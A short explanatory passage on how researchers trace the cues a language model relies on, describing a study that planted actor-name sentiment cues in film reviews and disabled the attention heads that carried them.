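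Finding the source of a cue requires more access to the model. With an open model, researchers could run the same test before and after fine-tuning, and with and without examples in the prompt. They could also plant a cue, as *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) did by pairing actors' names in film reviews with a particular sentiment. Attention heads are small components that pass information between words. Disabling the ones that processed the names greatly reduced the names' influence and left the rest of the classification almost unchanged. Such a test can confirm that a model uses a known cue, but researchers must still decide which cues to look for.
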